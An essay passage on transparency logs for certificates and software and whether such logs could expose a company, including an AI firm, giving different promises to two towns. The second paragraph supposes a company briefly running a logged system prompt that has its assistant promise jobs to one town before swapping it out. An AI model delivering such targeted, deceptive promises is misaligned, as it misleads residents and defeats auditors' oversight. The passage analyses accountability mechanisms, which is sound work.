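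Hof and Carle also found a way to target a victim without a split view. The attacker logs a malicious version 1.2.1, gives it only to the victim, and immediately releases a clean version 1.3.0 to everyone. Everyone sees the same log, which contains both versions, but hardly anyone installs the bad one or has a reason to examine it. They propose publishing updates on a fixed schedule, or raising an alarm when two come close together.

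An AI company could do the same with system prompts. It might log a prompt that tells its assistant to promise jobs, use it for ten minutes with people in the east town, and then log a new one. The entry would remain as evidence, but somebody would have to read it and find out who was using the assistant at the time. Companies also have good reasons to use different prompts for different products, so having many prompts in a log would not be suspicious in itself.

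It is also hard to show that the logged prompt is the one in use. With open software, anyone can rebuild a program from the logged source code and check whether it matches the version people receive. But a person talking to an assistant sees only its answers, which vary even when the prompt stays the same. Unless the server can prove what it is running, as Apple says its servers must, the company could log one prompt and use another.

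### What a log can't settle

A log can show that everyone received the same text, but not that the text is true. Witnesses don't examine the entries. Benjamin and colleagues say that their design doesn't stop an authority from issuing a false certificate, and only ensures that browsers reject the certificate or the site's owner can see it. This works well for certificates because the bank knows which ones it asked for, but nobody in either town knows how many people a future plant will employ.

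The log would still limit what the company could say. If the company had to enter every promise in one log that both towns read, it would be in much the same position as at a joint meeting. It could log both leaflets, labelled by town, without breaking the log's rules, but then anyone could compare the two figures.

Conversations with an AI assistant are much harder to check this way. Two people who ask about the plant may get different answers because one asked about construction work and the other about permanent jobs, or because the model's answers vary by chance. Their conversations should have different hashes, so a mismatch would not be evidence of deception. The company could instead sign each answer. Two residents with contradictory answers could then prove that both came from the assistant, but they would still need repeated tests to find out whether it was treating the towns differently.

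Finally, a log covers only what somebody enters in it. Certificate logs can work because browsers enforce them. Chrome can refuse to connect to a site whose certificate has no promise from a log, so sites have little reason to buy certificates from an authority that skips the log. An app could likewise refuse to install unlogged software or display an unlogged policy. But people will read a leaflet even if it isn't in a log, and they can't check a phone call against one before they listen. A resident who finds an unlogged leaflet promising 400 jobs can ask the company why it isn't in the log, but the leaflet has no digital signature, so the company can reply that somebody else printed it.
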